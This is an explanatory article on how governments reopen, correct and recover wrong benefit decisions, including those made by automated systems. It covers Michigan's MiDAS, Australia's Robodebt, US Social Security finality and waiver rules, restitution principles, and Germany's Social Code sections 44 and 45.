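# Reopening and correcting wrong automated benefit decisions: who pays, and for how long

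## What it means to close, reopen and correct a benefit decision

Governments pay pensions, unemployment benefit and help with childcare through individual decisions, in which an agency decides that a person qualifies, works out an amount and sends a notice. Some decisions are wrong, and the agency pays more than the law allows (an overpayment) or less than it requires (an underpayment). A clerk's mistake usually affects one household, but a fault in a computer program, or a rule that leaves staff no discretion, can repeat the same mistake in thousands of decisions, and the agency may discover it only years later. It must then decide whether to change the old decisions, who should bear the cost, and whether a decision's age alone is a reason to leave it unchanged.

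Four cases from three countries show the problem, with computers doing very different shares of the work.

In 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which searched benefit records for discrepancies and issued fraud findings for many of them. A later review found an error rate of 93 per cent in the computer's findings, the Associated Press (2017) reported. According to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, the whole process could run without staff, from the first flag to the seizure of tax refunds and wages.

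Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, averaged people's annual income to estimate their fortnightly earnings and demanded repayments based on those estimates. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, the legal scholar Terry Carney (2026) counts 794,000 legally unfounded debts against 526,000 people. He describes the automation as little more than an older process for matching tax and benefit records, with the human investigators removed.

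Dutch tax officials made parents repay a whole year's childcare allowance over small discrepancies, sometimes going back five years, according to the *Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens* (2021) by the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law. The Dutch finance ministry, the Ministerie van Financiën, told parliament in its *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021) that software drafted the monthly decisions and a self-learning model picked out the riskiest, which people then reviewed without knowing why the model had chosen them.

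The US Social Security Administration (SSA) pays retirement, survivors' and disability insurance, along with a means-tested benefit called Supplemental Security Income (SSI), and it regularly asks people to return money it paid them by mistake. It is the least automated of the four and the most burdened by rules. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, explained in *Overpayments in the Social Security Administration's Programs* (2024) that some calculations are so complex that employees still have to work on them by hand.

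### How a decision becomes final, and what can happen afterwards

An agency can decide only on the facts it has. For SSA, these may include a person's earnings, marriage, household and savings, which can change from month to month. People report changes late or incorrectly. Staff process reports slowly, mistype figures or misapply the rules. Payments go out every month, but much of the wage data arrives quarterly or yearly, so an error can continue for some time before anyone could detect it, and much longer if nobody checks.

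A recipient who disagrees with a decision can appeal. Once the time for an ordinary appeal runs out, the decision becomes final and binds both the agency and the recipient. SSA holds itself to old decisions because people should be able to depend on them. Lawyers call this reliance, meaning that someone has spent money or made plans in the reasonable belief that a decision was right. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of a person who buys a more expensive home because of an award and cannot afford it when the mistake is discovered.

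An agency can sometimes change a final decision, either on its own initiative or because the recipient asks. This is called reopening. The agency can then correct the decision retroactively, which corrects both past and future payments, or prospectively, which changes only future payments.

If retroactive correction reveals an overpayment, the agency may try to recover it by sending a demand, withholding part of later benefits, or seizing wages or tax refunds. The recipient may ask for a waiver, which is a decision not to collect an overpayment that the recipient owes. A recipient who appeals disputes the debt or its amount, while one who seeks a waiver can accept both and still argue that repayment would be unfair. SSA grants waivers to people who did not cause the overpayment if repayment would leave them without money for ordinary living expenses or would be unjust for certain other reasons,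 such as their reliance on the payments.

Courts and legislatures can also intervene outside this ordinary sequence. A court may find that a decision was void, meaning so defective in law that it never had legal effect. In principle there is then nothing to reopen, and the agency cannot defend the decision on the ground that nobody appealed in time. A legislature can instead pass a retrospective validation statute, which makes past unlawful decisions lawful from the date they were made. Carney recounts that Australia used retrospective legislation and a compensation scheme to resolve a separate error in how its computers assigned earnings to payment fortnights.

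When the same error has affected many decisions, an agency may attempt a mass correction, a programme that revisits all of them. It can examine the cases one at a time, as Michigan agreed in a court settlement to do with its automated fraud findings. It can also change all the decisions at once. In 2020 the Australian government decided to reduce to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaged income, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in 2023. Cancelling a whole group of debts is quicker than reviewing each one, but it also forgives anyone who did owe money.

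### Four clocks

Public debate often treats "the time limit" on benefit debts as one thing. There are four, and each stops a different action.

A decision becomes final if the recipient doesn't challenge it by the appeal deadline, which is short. SSA generally allows 60 days from the day a person receives an overpayment notice, and Michigan allowed 30 days to challenge a fraud finding. A waiver request is separate from an appeal, and a person can make one to SSA at any time, even after repaying the whole debt.

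A reopening limit is the period after which a final decision can no longer be changed. It usually lasts years and applies to both the agency and the claimant. In Social Security's insurance programme, the limit is one or four years, depending on the reason for reopening. There is no limit for fraud and some other grounds.

The recovery limit is the deadline after which the agency may no longer charge or collect an overpayment. Australia had a six-year limit on court proceedings to recover benefit debts until a 2016 statute removed it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended restoring it because it saw no reason to treat benefit recipients differently from other debtors. American law sets no limit on how far back SSA may look when it calculates an overpayment. If someone was a child when the overpayment occurred, SSA can collect it when that person claims their own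 benefit, possibly more than 40 years later.

SSA's four-year limit on reopening determines whether it may revise a decision. There is no limit on how far back SSA can look once a revision is allowed, so in a fraud case, for example, every overpaid month can count towards the debt.

Finally, the claim deadline is the time within which a wronged person must sue or apply for compensation. The clock can start on the day of the notice, the day the state takes the money, or the day the person first learns of either. The starting date matters a great deal because these days can be far apart. Lawsuits are also slow, even when they begin on time. Michigan switched off its automatic fraud findings in August 2015, according to the 2023 federal appeals ruling on FindLaw. In January 2024, a state court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people, according to Carr (2024), *Case Over the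 Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*.

Changing one time limit does not change the others. Suppose a parliament enacts only a six-year recovery limit. A person who missed the appeal deadline still cannot appeal, and the agency can still reopen the decision and cut next month's payment. Someone who has already paid a debt that had no legal basis gets no refund under the new limit and has to bring a claim before the claim deadline.

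### An error of $100 a month

An invented example shows how much depends on the choice of rule. An agency makes a mistake in awarding a woman's pension and overpays her by $100 a month for 96 months, a total of $9,600. She reported everything correctly and has spent the money. The same agency underpays a man by the same amount for the same period, and the matching rule applies to his arrears.

| Rule | She received $100 a month too much | He received $100 a month too little |
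|---|---|---|
| Full retroactive correction | She repays $9,600 | The public pays him $9,600 |
| Six-year limit | She repays $7,200; the public bears $2,400 | The public pays him $7,200; he loses $2,400 |
| Prospective correction only | The public bears $9,600 | He loses $9,600 |
| No correction, even of future payments | The public bears $9,600, plus $100 for every further month | He loses $9,600, plus $100 for every further month |

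The six-year limit covers the most recent 72 months and excludes the first 24. Under the last rule, the sum keeps growing. If the pension runs for another ten years, the error will have cost $21,600.

Each step down the table helps her and hurts him, so the same time limit can seem humane to someone thinking about debts and confiscatory to someone thinking about arrears. A legislature could write a different rule for each of them, since finality doesn't require the same limit for both. That would be a choice about [who should pay for an official mistake](#).

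The dollar figures also don't show how repayment feels from month to month. If the agency corrects her pension and withholds another $100 a month to clear the debt, she lives on $200 a month less than she was used to, for eight years. Even if the agency corrects only future payments, her income drops by $100 from one month to the next. He has the opposite grievance, because he went without the money when he needed it, and a lump sum eight years late does not change that.

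SSA's insurance programme works as the bottom row of the table describes. The agency's auditor, the SSA Office of the Inspector General, explained why in *The Social Security Administration's Administrative Finality Policy* (2021). SSA does not count each month's insurance payment as a new decision, so once the time limit for reopening has passed, the original error generally carries into every later payment until the person dies or SSA has another occasion to make a new decision. The agency has told the public that it will go on paying too much in such cases "even though we know it is wrong". In SSI, each month's payment counts as a new decision, so SSA can correct the next one.

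The Inspector General's office also added up the past payment errors that its audits from 2005 to 2018 projected SSA had left uncorrected because of finality. Overpayments came to about $239 million and underpayments to about $432 million. Nearly all of the underpayments came from two audits of widows and widowers, so the totals partly reflect what the auditors chose to examine. Even so, they show that keeping old decisions closed can also hurt recipients.

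### What automation changes

A program makes the same mistake every time, whereas clerks working separately tend to make different ones. MiDAS followed "logic trees", branching rules that the unemployment agency supplied. If a claimant did not answer a questionnaire within 10 days online or 14 days on paper, the rules led to a finding that she had knowingly misled the agency. Certain multiple-choice answers led to the same finding even if she denied any intent, and the program could not establish what she had intended. Employees could carry out most of the steps themselves, but they applied the same trees, so their involvement gave claimants little protection. Robodebt was similar. The Royal Commission called its automation "extremely rigid", as quoted in the iTnews article *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*.

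Computers also let agencies search old cases with little staff time. One Michigan claimant in the *Cahoo* litigation had stopped drawing benefits in March 2012, well before MiDAS opened, and automated findings against her followed in November 2013 and January 2014. When an investigator has to review each old file, an agency has a practical reason to leave most of them closed, whatever the law permits. Automation removes that reason and can shift the work to the recipient. *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings*, an article in the Australian legal magazine LSJ, reported that Robodebt in effect made recipients prove that they owed nothing. They had to show what they had earned in particular fortnights, often long past.

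MiDAS usually made its findings at night and issued the notices automatically. Because of errors in notifying people, many claimants learned of a finding only after the 30-day appeal period had ended. In Australia, Carney calculates that only about one in 2,000 Robodebt errors reached an external tribunal. This weakens the usual case for treating a decision as final, which depends on a person who did not appeal having had a fair chance to do so. The Royal Commission recommended that people affected by automated government decisions have a clear path to review and a plain-language explanation of how the process works.

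The work of correcting errors has not fallen at the same rate. The Australian authorities had not tagged Robodebt cases as such, so finding the ones that had reached a tribunal meant inspecting files by hand, even though a uniform fault ought to be easy to trace. A lawful reopening also requires a new decision, notice and right of appeal for each person. SSA staff who reviewed the agency's finality rules from 2017 at first rejected correcting even future payments, partly because it would be harsh on people who relied on a steady amount and partly because of the work. They feared that appeals against the revised decisions would lengthen the queue for hearings, where the average case took as long as 595 days in the 2018 fiscal year.

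## Social Security's rules on reopening old decisions, from the 1950s

Since 1939, federal law has required the agency that runs Social Security to correct both overpayments and underpayments. That duty, now in the U.S. Code's *Overpayments and underpayments*, has no time limit. The limits on reopening come from regulations, which the Social Security Administration (SSA) can change without a new act of Congress. In *Rules of Administrative Finality* (2013), a request for public comments, SSA said it had not revised some of these rules in sixty years, so the oldest date from the early 1950s or before.

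### How long a decision stays open

The periods for reopening a Social Security Administration (SSA) decision run from the date of the first notice, and a later appeal does not restart them. The periods for insurance benefits are in the SSA's *Conditions for reopening*, last amended in 2010. The periods for SSI are in a separate SSA regulation, also titled *Conditions for reopening* (1980), last amended in 1994.

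| Ground for reopening | Insurance benefits | SSI |
|---|---|---|
| Any reason | 12 months | 12 months |
| Good cause | Four years | Two years |
| Fraud or "similar fault" | Any time | Any time |
| Clerical or obvious error that hurt the recipient | Any time | Two years |

eCFR's *Good cause for reopening*, the government's online text of the insurance rule as of July 2026, limits good cause to three cases: someone produces new and material evidence, SSA made a clerical error in calculating the benefit, or the evidence SSA already had clearly shows a mistake. A new interpretation of the law is not enough by itself.

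That exclusion matters when one mistake has affected many people. If the Social Security Administration (SSA) has misread a statute in thousands of awards and a court corrects it, the ruling alone is not good cause for reopening awards more than a year old. SSA's *Title XVI Administrative Finality* (2026), the manual chapter for SSI staff, contains one exception, for decisions that depended on a law the Supreme Court later found unconstitutional. SSA treats these decisions as obviously wrong, so staff can use the ordinary reopening rules for decisions that disregarded a same-sex marriage under the laws the Court struck down in 2013 and 2015.

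In both programmes, SSA can reopen a decision at any time for fraud or similar fault, but it must consider whether a disability, limited education or poor English affected what the person did. The insurance rules also allow reopening at any time for some rarer events, such as when a worker SSA believed dead turns out to be alive, or when a survivor is convicted of intentionally killing the person whose earnings record supports the benefit.

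The insurance rules also favour recipients when a decision contains a clerical or obvious error. SSA can correct the error at any time if the decision was unfavourable to the person, but only within four years if it was too generous. SSI has no such provision. SSA says this is because it reassesses SSI every month and so has more chances to correct the record. Even so, someone underpaid SSI for five years gets the right amount from now on but loses at least the first three years of arrears.

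Even in the insurance programme, the mistake has to be visible in evidence that the Social Security Administration (SSA) had when it decided. SSA's *Relationship Between Statute of Limitations and Administrative Finality* (2023), another part of the manual, gives the example of B. Jones, who claimed a retirement pension in 1984. The earnings record showed nothing for 1979. Jones insisted on having worked that year but had no proof, and the employer had closed. In September 1989, Jones found old papers showing $1,500 in wages. Because the decision was almost five years old by then, SSA would add the wages to the record but pay the higher pension only from September 1989. If Jones had found the papers within four years of the decision, SSA could have paid arrears back to the first month. If a late correction to an earnings record would lower a pension, SSA does not change the payments.

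People who missed the appeal deadline for a good reason can ask SSA to accept a late appeal, and if it does, the reopening limits no longer apply. In an example from the SSI chapter, a man's representative payee, the person who managed his benefits, died in 2004. Staff assumed that the recipient himself had died, stopped his payments and sent him no notice. A relative brought him to a field office nine years later. SSA accepted a late appeal because he had never received a notice, and paid him everything back to April 2004. A reopening would have reached back two years at most. For people who learned of a decision too late, as the Michigan claimants did, a late appeal could bring years more benefits than a reopening.

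SSA sometimes starts an investigation before the period for reopening a decision expires and finishes it afterwards. It presumes that staff pursued the investigation diligently if they finish within six months. If staff did not pursue it diligently, they can revise the decision only in the recipient's favour.

### Why SSA goes on paying the wrong amount

An insurance award is a single decision, so once the period for reopening it has passed, the amount is fixed for the future as well as the past. In SSI, the agency makes a new decision every month because it "deems" that nothing relevant has changed. Besides correcting the next payment, staff can go back over the monthly decisions of the past year, or the past two years if they have good cause. (The device does not apply to medical questions, such as whether the person is disabled.)

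The invented woman and man whose payments were each wrong by $100 a month illustrate the effect. Suppose SSA discovers both errors after 96 months, it has good cause to reopen any decision still within the longer period, and neither person committed fraud.

| Situation after 96 months | Insurance benefit | SSI |
|---|---|---|
| She received too much | She owes nothing and keeps the extra $100 a month | She owes up to $2,400, and SSA corrects later payments |
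| He received too little, and the file always showed the error | SSA can pay him all $9,600 and correct later payments | SSA can pay him up to $2,400 and corrects later payments |
| He received too little, and only new evidence shows it | He usually gets nothing, for the past or the future | SSA can pay him up to $2,400 and corrects later payments |

If SSA had found a clerical error in her insurance award after three years, it could have reopened the award and charged her the full $3,600. If it had found the error after four years and a day, it could not have charged her anything, and she would have kept the higher pension.

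Disability awards are less secure than they appear from the table, because SSA periodically checks whether recipients are still disabled. When staff notice an obvious error in an award too late to reopen it, the Social Security Administration (2021) directs them to use that review instead. But even within the reopening period, SSA generally cannot take back a disability award on medical grounds unless the person's health has improved or an exception applies.

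A new reopening rule could not fix some errors, because the Social Security Act itself limits when SSA can remove wages from an old earnings record, and only Congress could change that. In another example from the manual, D. Smith's pension depended partly on $5,400 earned in 1982 from domestic work in the home of Smith's own child. SSA learned of this in 1988, too late to remove the wages, so it regards the pension as correct.

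### The waiver test

The statute behind SSA's waivers forbids recovering an overpayment from a person who is "without fault" if recovery would "defeat the purpose" of the programme or be "against equity and good conscience".

Under the Social Security Administration's *Fault* (1969), recipients are at fault if they made a statement they knew or should have known was incorrect, withheld information they knew or should have known was important, or accepted a payment they knew or could have been expected to know was wrong. The agency's own blame does not cancel the debt, so a pensioner who noticed that the cheques were too large and kept quiet can owe the money even if the agency alone made the mistake.

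Under the Social Security Administration's *Defeat the purpose of Title II* (1967), recovering an overpayment defeats the purpose of the programme if it would take income the person needs for ordinary living expenses. Staff apply this test using fixed limits from the agency's *Defeat the Purpose (Ability to Repay) of Title II and Title XVI* (2025). The household must have no more than $250 a month left after its expenses and no more than $6,000 in savings and other resources. The resource limit is $10,000 if the person has one other family member in the household, plus $1,200 for each further member. The home, two vehicles and retirement accounts do not count towards this limit.

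Staff do not question how people live, so even restaurant meals every night count as ordinary expenses. But staff do count savings. In one of the manual's examples, a man called Jerry has only $50 left each month but $16,000 in the bank, so he fails the test. A person with savings can therefore have to repay when someone with the same income and no savings would not.

The "equity and good conscience" test mainly protects people who relied on a mistaken award, and their finances are irrelevant to it. The Social Security Administration's *Against equity and good conscience; defined* describes a widow who enrols her daughter in a private school because their new benefits make it affordable. Almost a year later, SSA discovers that the dead worker was not insured, so neither of them was entitled to benefits. The widow has no other money for the school fees. Recovery would be unjust because the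 award led her to take on an obligation that left her worse off than if she had never received it. The same regulation protects a man who gave up his job after a mistaken pension award and, when SSA found its error three years later, was too old to get the job back or find another.

Spending the money does not by itself count as reliance. Under the Social Security Administration's *Against Equity and Good Conscience* (2024), signing a lease on a more expensive home can count, but losing a deposit on an expensive holiday does not. SSA will also treat recovery as unjust if it cannot find documents to support the debt, which is especially relevant to old debts. The same applies to adults whom SSA overpaid as children while someone else managed their benefits, though only for the balance still outstanding at 18. Childhood debts that SSA can pursue decades later can therefore now be waived, but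 only if the person asks.

The main practical difference between a waiver and a reopening limit is that recipients have to apply for a waiver. They need to know it exists, fill in a form and often hand over financial records, though a waiver can take account of their need and whether they were to blame. A reopening limit protects recipients even if they have never heard of it, and regardless of their wealth.

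### Two Supreme Court cases

*Califano v. Sanders* (1977) decided what recipients can do when SSA refuses to reopen a decision. Sanders applied for disability benefits in January 1964 because of epilepsy and blackouts. SSA turned him down, its Appeals Council upheld the denial in June 1966, and he did not go to court. Almost seven years later he applied again on the same grounds. An administrative law judge, who hears cases within the agency, found that his evidence only repeated what SSA already had. The judge saw no obvious error in the old decision and declined to reopen it.

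A federal appeals court held that judges could review the refusal for abuse of discretion under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on challenging federal agencies. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed. Justice William Brennan wrote that the Administrative Procedure Act did not by itself give the courts jurisdiction, and that the Social Security Act allowed review only of a final decision "made after a hearing". SSA can refuse to reopen a case without a hearing. Brennan also reasoned that if courts could review these refusals, anyone who had missed Congress's 60-day deadline for going to court could avoid it by asking for a reopening and suing over the refusal. The Court left an exception for constitutional claims.

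This reasoning is persuasive for Sanders, who had already had a hearing and a chance to sue, and who came back with the same evidence. It is much less persuasive for a person who could not have discovered the error in time, but the ruling applies equally to both. Even when an underpayment is obvious and SSA may correct it at any time, a court ordinarily will not order it to do so.

In practice, the Social Security Administration (SSA) is more generous than the law requires. Its *Reopening and Revising Determinations and Decisions* says staff will usually reopen a case that meets the conditions and the time limit. SSA's *Reopening and Revising a Determination or Decision* (2026) makes it policy to look at the evidence whenever someone asks for a reopening. It also tells staff not to mention any right of appeal in the letter refusing a request.

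*Califano v. Yamasaki* (1979) concerned people from whom SSA was trying to recover overpayments. At the time, SSA decided from its records that it had overpaid someone and notified the person by post. The recipient could dispute the debt or ask for a waiver, but only in writing, and one of seven regional offices reviewed the papers. If the office refused, SSA began to cut or stop the monthly benefit. The recipient could put the case in person to someone with authority to decide it only after that.

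Recipients in Hawaii brought one class action, and another covered most of the rest of the country. The U.S. Supreme Court distinguished disputes about the debt from requests to waive it. Justice Harry Blackmun wrote that whether SSA overpaid someone is usually a matter of arithmetic, which officials can check on paper. Waiver depends on fault and fairness, so a person who requests one must be offered an oral hearing before recovery starts. The Court based this requirement on the statute's wording that "there shall be no adjustment" of benefits for people who qualify for a waiver, so it did not need to decide whether the Constitution also required a waiver hearing. Under SSA's current procedure, when staff cannot approve a waiver on financial grounds, an independent decision-maker reviews the file and holds a personal conference.

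The Court also allowed a nationwide class action and an injunction, though only for people who had filed a request with SSA. A court can therefore change how SSA treats thousands of alleged debtors at once. Under *Sanders*, someone who wants SSA to reopen an old refusal has no comparable remedy unless they raise a constitutional claim.

### What the auditors found

For its May 2021 review, the SSA Office of the Inspector General used its own reports on finality from 2005 to 2019 instead of drawing a new sample of cases. Between June 2020 and April 2021, its auditors added up those reports' estimates of the money that SSA had left uncorrected. They also studied other agencies' rules and the notes of the SSA workgroup that was reconsidering the policy.

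Eight audits had estimated that past errors affected about 268,000 people, with $239 million in overpayments and $432 million in underpayments. Insurance accounted for $156 million of the projected overpayments and $417 million of the underpayments. SSI accounted for $83 million of the overpayments but only $15 million of the underpayments.

The insurance underpayments come from two audits of widows and widowers. One covered about 110,000 people who had been eligible for benefits from an earlier month and lost an average of about $2,600 each. The other covered about 9,200 people who would have received more if they had delayed claiming retirement benefits, and who lost an average of about $14,300 each. Most of the insurance overpayments come from a 2007 audit, in which 44,000 people had received an average of about $3,200 too much.

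These totals add projections from separate audits of particular groups and are not an estimate for all Social Security cases, so they do not show whether finality costs recipients or the public more overall.

Five audits also projected future errors in SSA's insurance payments to about 49,000 people. Three projected $70 million in errors over the recipients' lifetimes, and the other two projected $56 million a year. Most of the annual figure came from a 2018 audit of people whose government pensions should have reduced their Social Security under two special rules. Congress has since abolished both rules, so that projection no longer describes current payments.

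SSA's official estimates of improper payments include none of these overpayments, because the agency does not regard the excess as improper if staff applied the finality rules correctly, even when it knows the original award was wrong. This makes the cost of the policy hard for Congress or anyone else to see.

Staff do not always follow the limits. An audit in 2005 estimated that SSA had charged SSI recipients about $75 million for overpayments beyond the two-year period without finding fraud or similar fault. The rule gave those recipients a complete defense, but they had to know about it to use it.

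### Attempts to change the rules

The Inspector General's office first recommended in 2007 that SSA correct future insurance payments whenever it discovered an error. SSA refused, saying that four years was a reasonable time to find its own mistakes and that cutting benefits later would cause hardship, damage public trust and take staff away from other work. By 2012, SSA had agreed to reconsider.

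In the 2013 notice, officials asked whether the two programmes should have the same time limit for reopening a decision for good cause, and whether SSA should have longer than 12 months to reopen one for any reason. They also asked whether SSA should be able to correct current and future payments when it could no longer correct past ones. They acknowledged that the existing rules could block a correction whether it would help or hurt the beneficiary.

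Only seven responses arrived. Three opposed correcting continuing payments and argued that SSA should concentrate on getting decisions right the first time. The other four did not address the point. The National Organization of Social Security Claimants' Representatives argued that Congress's failure to fund the agency had done more than the reopening rules to prevent correct and timely decisions. More money might well prevent new errors, but it would not help people whose awards were already wrong.

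SSA next asked the Law Library of Congress to study seven other federal agencies and seven other countries. The Law Library reported in 2016 that many of them also limited how far back they looked for overpayments. It did not examine whether they refused to correct continuing payments, which was the question in dispute. The Inspector General's staff found two federal agencies that were more willing to correct continuing payments. The Railroad Retirement Board can reopen a pension at any time if it failed to apply certain reductions, and the lower amount takes effect only from the month after the correction. The Department of Veterans Affairs can lower an award because it has changed its opinion of the case, and the lower amount takes effect the day after the higher payments stop.

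The workgroup that at first rejected prospective correction began in March 2017 with staff from nine SSA offices. Its concern about hardship applies only to people who are overpaid, so it does not justify continuing to underpay a widow. Its concern about appeals had become less pressing by September 2020, when the average wait for a hearing had fallen to 355 days, although SSA still considered that a backlog.

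The group met seven times in 2017, three times in 2018 and once in 2019, and then turned to gathering data. SSA told the auditors that the main obstacle was a lack of data, because it had no specific source of information on how finality worked in practice. It expected to present options to the Commissioner in fiscal year 2021 and to put any changes into effect by the end of 2022.

That date passed, and it is unclear whether the options reached the Commissioner. In July 2023 the Social Security Administration (SSA) still told staff not to lower a pension when they could correct the earnings record but could no longer reopen the award. The government's regulatory agenda of July 2026 listed fifteen proposed or final Social Security rules. The Empire Justice Center's *SSA Announces Its 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026), a summary by a New York legal advocacy group, does not discuss reopening. When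 SSA revised its manual on reopening disability decisions on 20 October 2026, it kept the limits of 12 months and four years.

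## Who should pay for an official mistake: principles and European law, 1980 to 2021

Social Security must correct wrong payments, but it also limits when decisions can be reopened and has a test for waiving repayment. Each of these rules reflects an older idea about who should bear a loss that an official caused. The ideas conflict most sharply in cases like that of the hypothetical woman who was overpaid $9,600 through no fault of her own and has spent the money.

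### Legality and reliance

Under the principle of legality, nobody may keep public money that the law did not grant. Otherwise an official could accidentally give away money that the legislature had refused to spend. The US Supreme Court relied on this argument in *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990). Charles Richmond, a former Navy welder with a disability pension, asked Navy staff how much he could earn without losing it. They gave him an out-of-date answer, he took on extra work driving a school bus, and he lost six months of his pension, $3,993. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that a court could not order a payment that no statute authorised, even if an official's advice had been wrong. He also worried that if wrong advice bound the government, agencies would give less advice.

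But the rule left Richmond worse off because he had asked. Agencies also tend to apply legality only in their own favour. Applied strictly, it would require them to find everyone they had underpaid and pay all the arrears, however old.

The principle of reliance starts instead from the recipient's position. Lawyers developed it most fully in the law of restitution, which governs the return of money that someone holds without a good legal reason. In England, a person who pays by mistake can usually reclaim the money, but since *Lipkin Gorman v Karpnale* (1991) the recipient has had a defence called change of position. In that case, a solicitor had stolen money from his firm and gambled it at a London club. The club had acted honestly and paid out some winnings, so the House of Lords made it return only what it had kept. The defence protects honest recipients to the extent that a change in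 their circumstances would make repayment unjust. Someone who received £5,000 by mistake and gave £2,000 of it to charity because of the windfall would owe £3,000.

Lord Goff added that spending the money is not enough, because the recipient might have spent the same amount anyway. This rule makes sense for a casino or a well-paid professional, but applied strictly to benefits, it gives the least protection to people who spend an overpayment on rent and food. English judges have sometimes been more flexible. In *Philip Collins Ltd v Davis* (2000), the singer Phil Collins's company had overpaid royalties to two musicians for years. Neither could show exactly where the money had gone, but the judge accepted that they had lived more expensively because of it, and let the company deduct only half of the overpayment from their future royalties.

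Even the flexible version favours people who spend over people who save. If two pensioners are overpaid the same amount, and one spends it while the other saves it, only the saver has to repay it. Reliance also doesn't help the underpaid man, because he could hardly have made plans based on money he never received.

An agency may not be allowed to use these private-law rules. In 2010 the UK Supreme Court held that the British benefits department could not, because the social security statute then in force had its own rules on recovery. Under those rules, claimants generally had to repay only if they had misrepresented or failed to disclose something. Parliament changed the law in 2012 for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, and the department can now recover an overpayment that was entirely its own mistake.

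### Fault, prevention and the taxpayer

That older British statute made recovery depend on fault, as the Social Security waiver test partly does. A fault test is appealing because people who lied should repay and people who told the truth should not. But it requires the agency to establish what each person knew, which is expensive to do well, and Michigan's questionnaires showed how easily it can be done badly. The more complicated the benefit, the less reasonable it is to say that a recipient should have noticed the mistake. A fault test also doesn't determine who should pay when both sides were careless or when neither was.

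The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed another test in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), which places the loss on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, so that they have a reason to prevent the next one. Recipients can report a marriage or a new job more cheaply than an agency can discover it. The agency can prevent miscalculations more cheaply, especially when decisions are automated, because it chose the program and can test it, and one repair prevents thousands of errors that each recipient would have to find alone. On this view, a limit on recovery also gives the agency a reason to look for its mistakes early.

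This assumes that agencies respond to financial losses as companies do. Daryl Levinson, another American legal scholar, disputed that in *Making Government Pay* (2000). He argued that officials respond to political pressure and that the money comes from taxpayers, so making a government pay may not change what it does. An agency that does respond to losses might protect itself by demanding more proof from every claimant and delaying everyone's payments. Calabresi's test therefore works best where the money comes out of a budget that someone has to defend.

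Calabresi also saw value in spreading losses, because many small losses usually do less harm than one large one. The woman's $9,600 comes to less than a cent each when divided among a million taxpayers. But the same reasoning would justify paying for almost any misfortune, and it does not explain why public money should go to her instead of a neighbour the agency correctly turned down.

The total is sometimes large. In *The Italian Constitutional Court and Balancing the Budget*, Bergonzini asks what a court should do when striking down a law would upset the public finances, and compares two rulings from 2015. In February the Italian court abolished a tax on energy companies for the future only, so they got no refund of what they had already paid. In March it struck down a freeze on pension increases without limiting the ruling to the future. The bill ran to billions of euros, and the government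 then repaid pensioners only part of what they had lost.

The remaining principle is equal treatment, which matters most when one error has affected many people. Suppose a program makes the same mistake in two decisions, and only one recipient appeals. She may have had a lawyer, or opened the letter in time, but neither affects what the law entitled the two of them to. However, she also took on the trouble and risk of appealing, and if everyone else gets the same result years later, the appeal deadline does little to make decisions final.

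When Germany's Constitutional Court declares a statute void, earlier final decisions based on it generally stand, but the authorities may no longer enforce them. People who have already paid under such a decision cannot reclaim the money, even though those who have not yet paid no longer have to. This compromise saves the state from mass refunds but treats people who paid promptly worse than those who held out.

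### Germany's two rules for two kinds of mistake

Germany has separate rules for social benefits in Book X of the Social Code, which parliament enacted in 1980. These rules treat decisions as final by default. As the legal publisher Mohr Siebeck (2026) explains in a teaching note on general administrative law, even an unlawful decision normally becomes final for the sake of legal certainty, and the power to withdraw it is an exception. Book X contains two exceptions, one much stronger than the other, and which one applies depends on whom the mistake hurt.

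Section 44 covers decisions that wrongly denied someone a benefit or set it too low. According to the text in the staff instructions of the Bundesagentur für Arbeit (2018), the federal employment agency, it applies if officials misapplied the law or relied on facts that turn out to be wrong. The agency must then withdraw the decision, even if the recipient missed the appeal deadline. In social law a person has a right to this withdrawal, while under the general rule for other kinds of decisions an authority "can" withdraw an unlawful final decision (Gesetze Bayern, *Art. 48 Rücknahme eines rechtswidrigen Verwaltungsakts*, the Bavarian version).

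Section 45 covers benefits that an agency wrongly granted or set too high. The recipient's reliance on such a benefit can prevent its withdrawal altogether. The Bundesagentur für Arbeit's *Prüfschritte zur Rücknahme eines rechtswidrigen begünstigenden VA nach § 45* (2009), a staff checklist, includes weighing that reliance against the public interest. Under the statute, reliance normally deserves protection if the recipient has used up the money or made commitments that are hard to undo. This is more generous than Lord Goff's rule, because ordinary spending counts.

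| | Benefit wrongly refused or too low (section 44) | Benefit wrongly granted or too high (section 45) |
|---|---|---|
| Must the agency correct the decision? | Yes, on request or on its own initiative | No; it may do so only if reliance does not stand in the way |
| How long does it have? | No general limit | For a continuing benefit, two years from notice; ten years or more if the recipient was seriously at fault |
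| What happens to past payments? | The agency pays up to four years of arrears | The recipient repays only if seriously at fault, and the agency must act within a year of learning the relevant facts |

Serious fault means that the recipient used deception, threats or bribery; gave false or incomplete information deliberately or through gross negligence, which is more than ordinary carelessness; or knew about the mistake or missed it through gross negligence.

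In the invented example, the man who received $100 a month too little for 96 months would have his pension corrected for the future and receive arrears of between $4,800 and about $5,900. The amount depends on when in the year he applies, because the four years run back from the start of that calendar year. The overpaid woman would repay nothing, and after eight years the agency could not lower her pension, because the two-year limit has passed.

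She would not necessarily keep the excess for life. Under section 48, the agency can withhold later increases until the lawful amount catches up. If she receives €1,100 a month, the law allows €1,000, and pensions rise by 3 per cent a year, her payment stays at €1,100 for three years and begins to rise in the fourth. This removes the excess gradually without cutting her payment. The American insurance programme's reopening rules contain no such provision. Adding one would answer much of the Social Security Administration's objection that correcting future payments is harsh.

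The two sections differ because the parties are in different positions. A person who receives an award plans around it. A state that wrongly refuses one has made no comparable plans, and it can absorb the arrears more easily than a household can absorb a debt. The Social Code also requires officials to interpret the law so that people's social rights take effect as fully as possible. To limit the state's costs, arrears go back no more than four years, the same period after which ordinary benefit claims expire.

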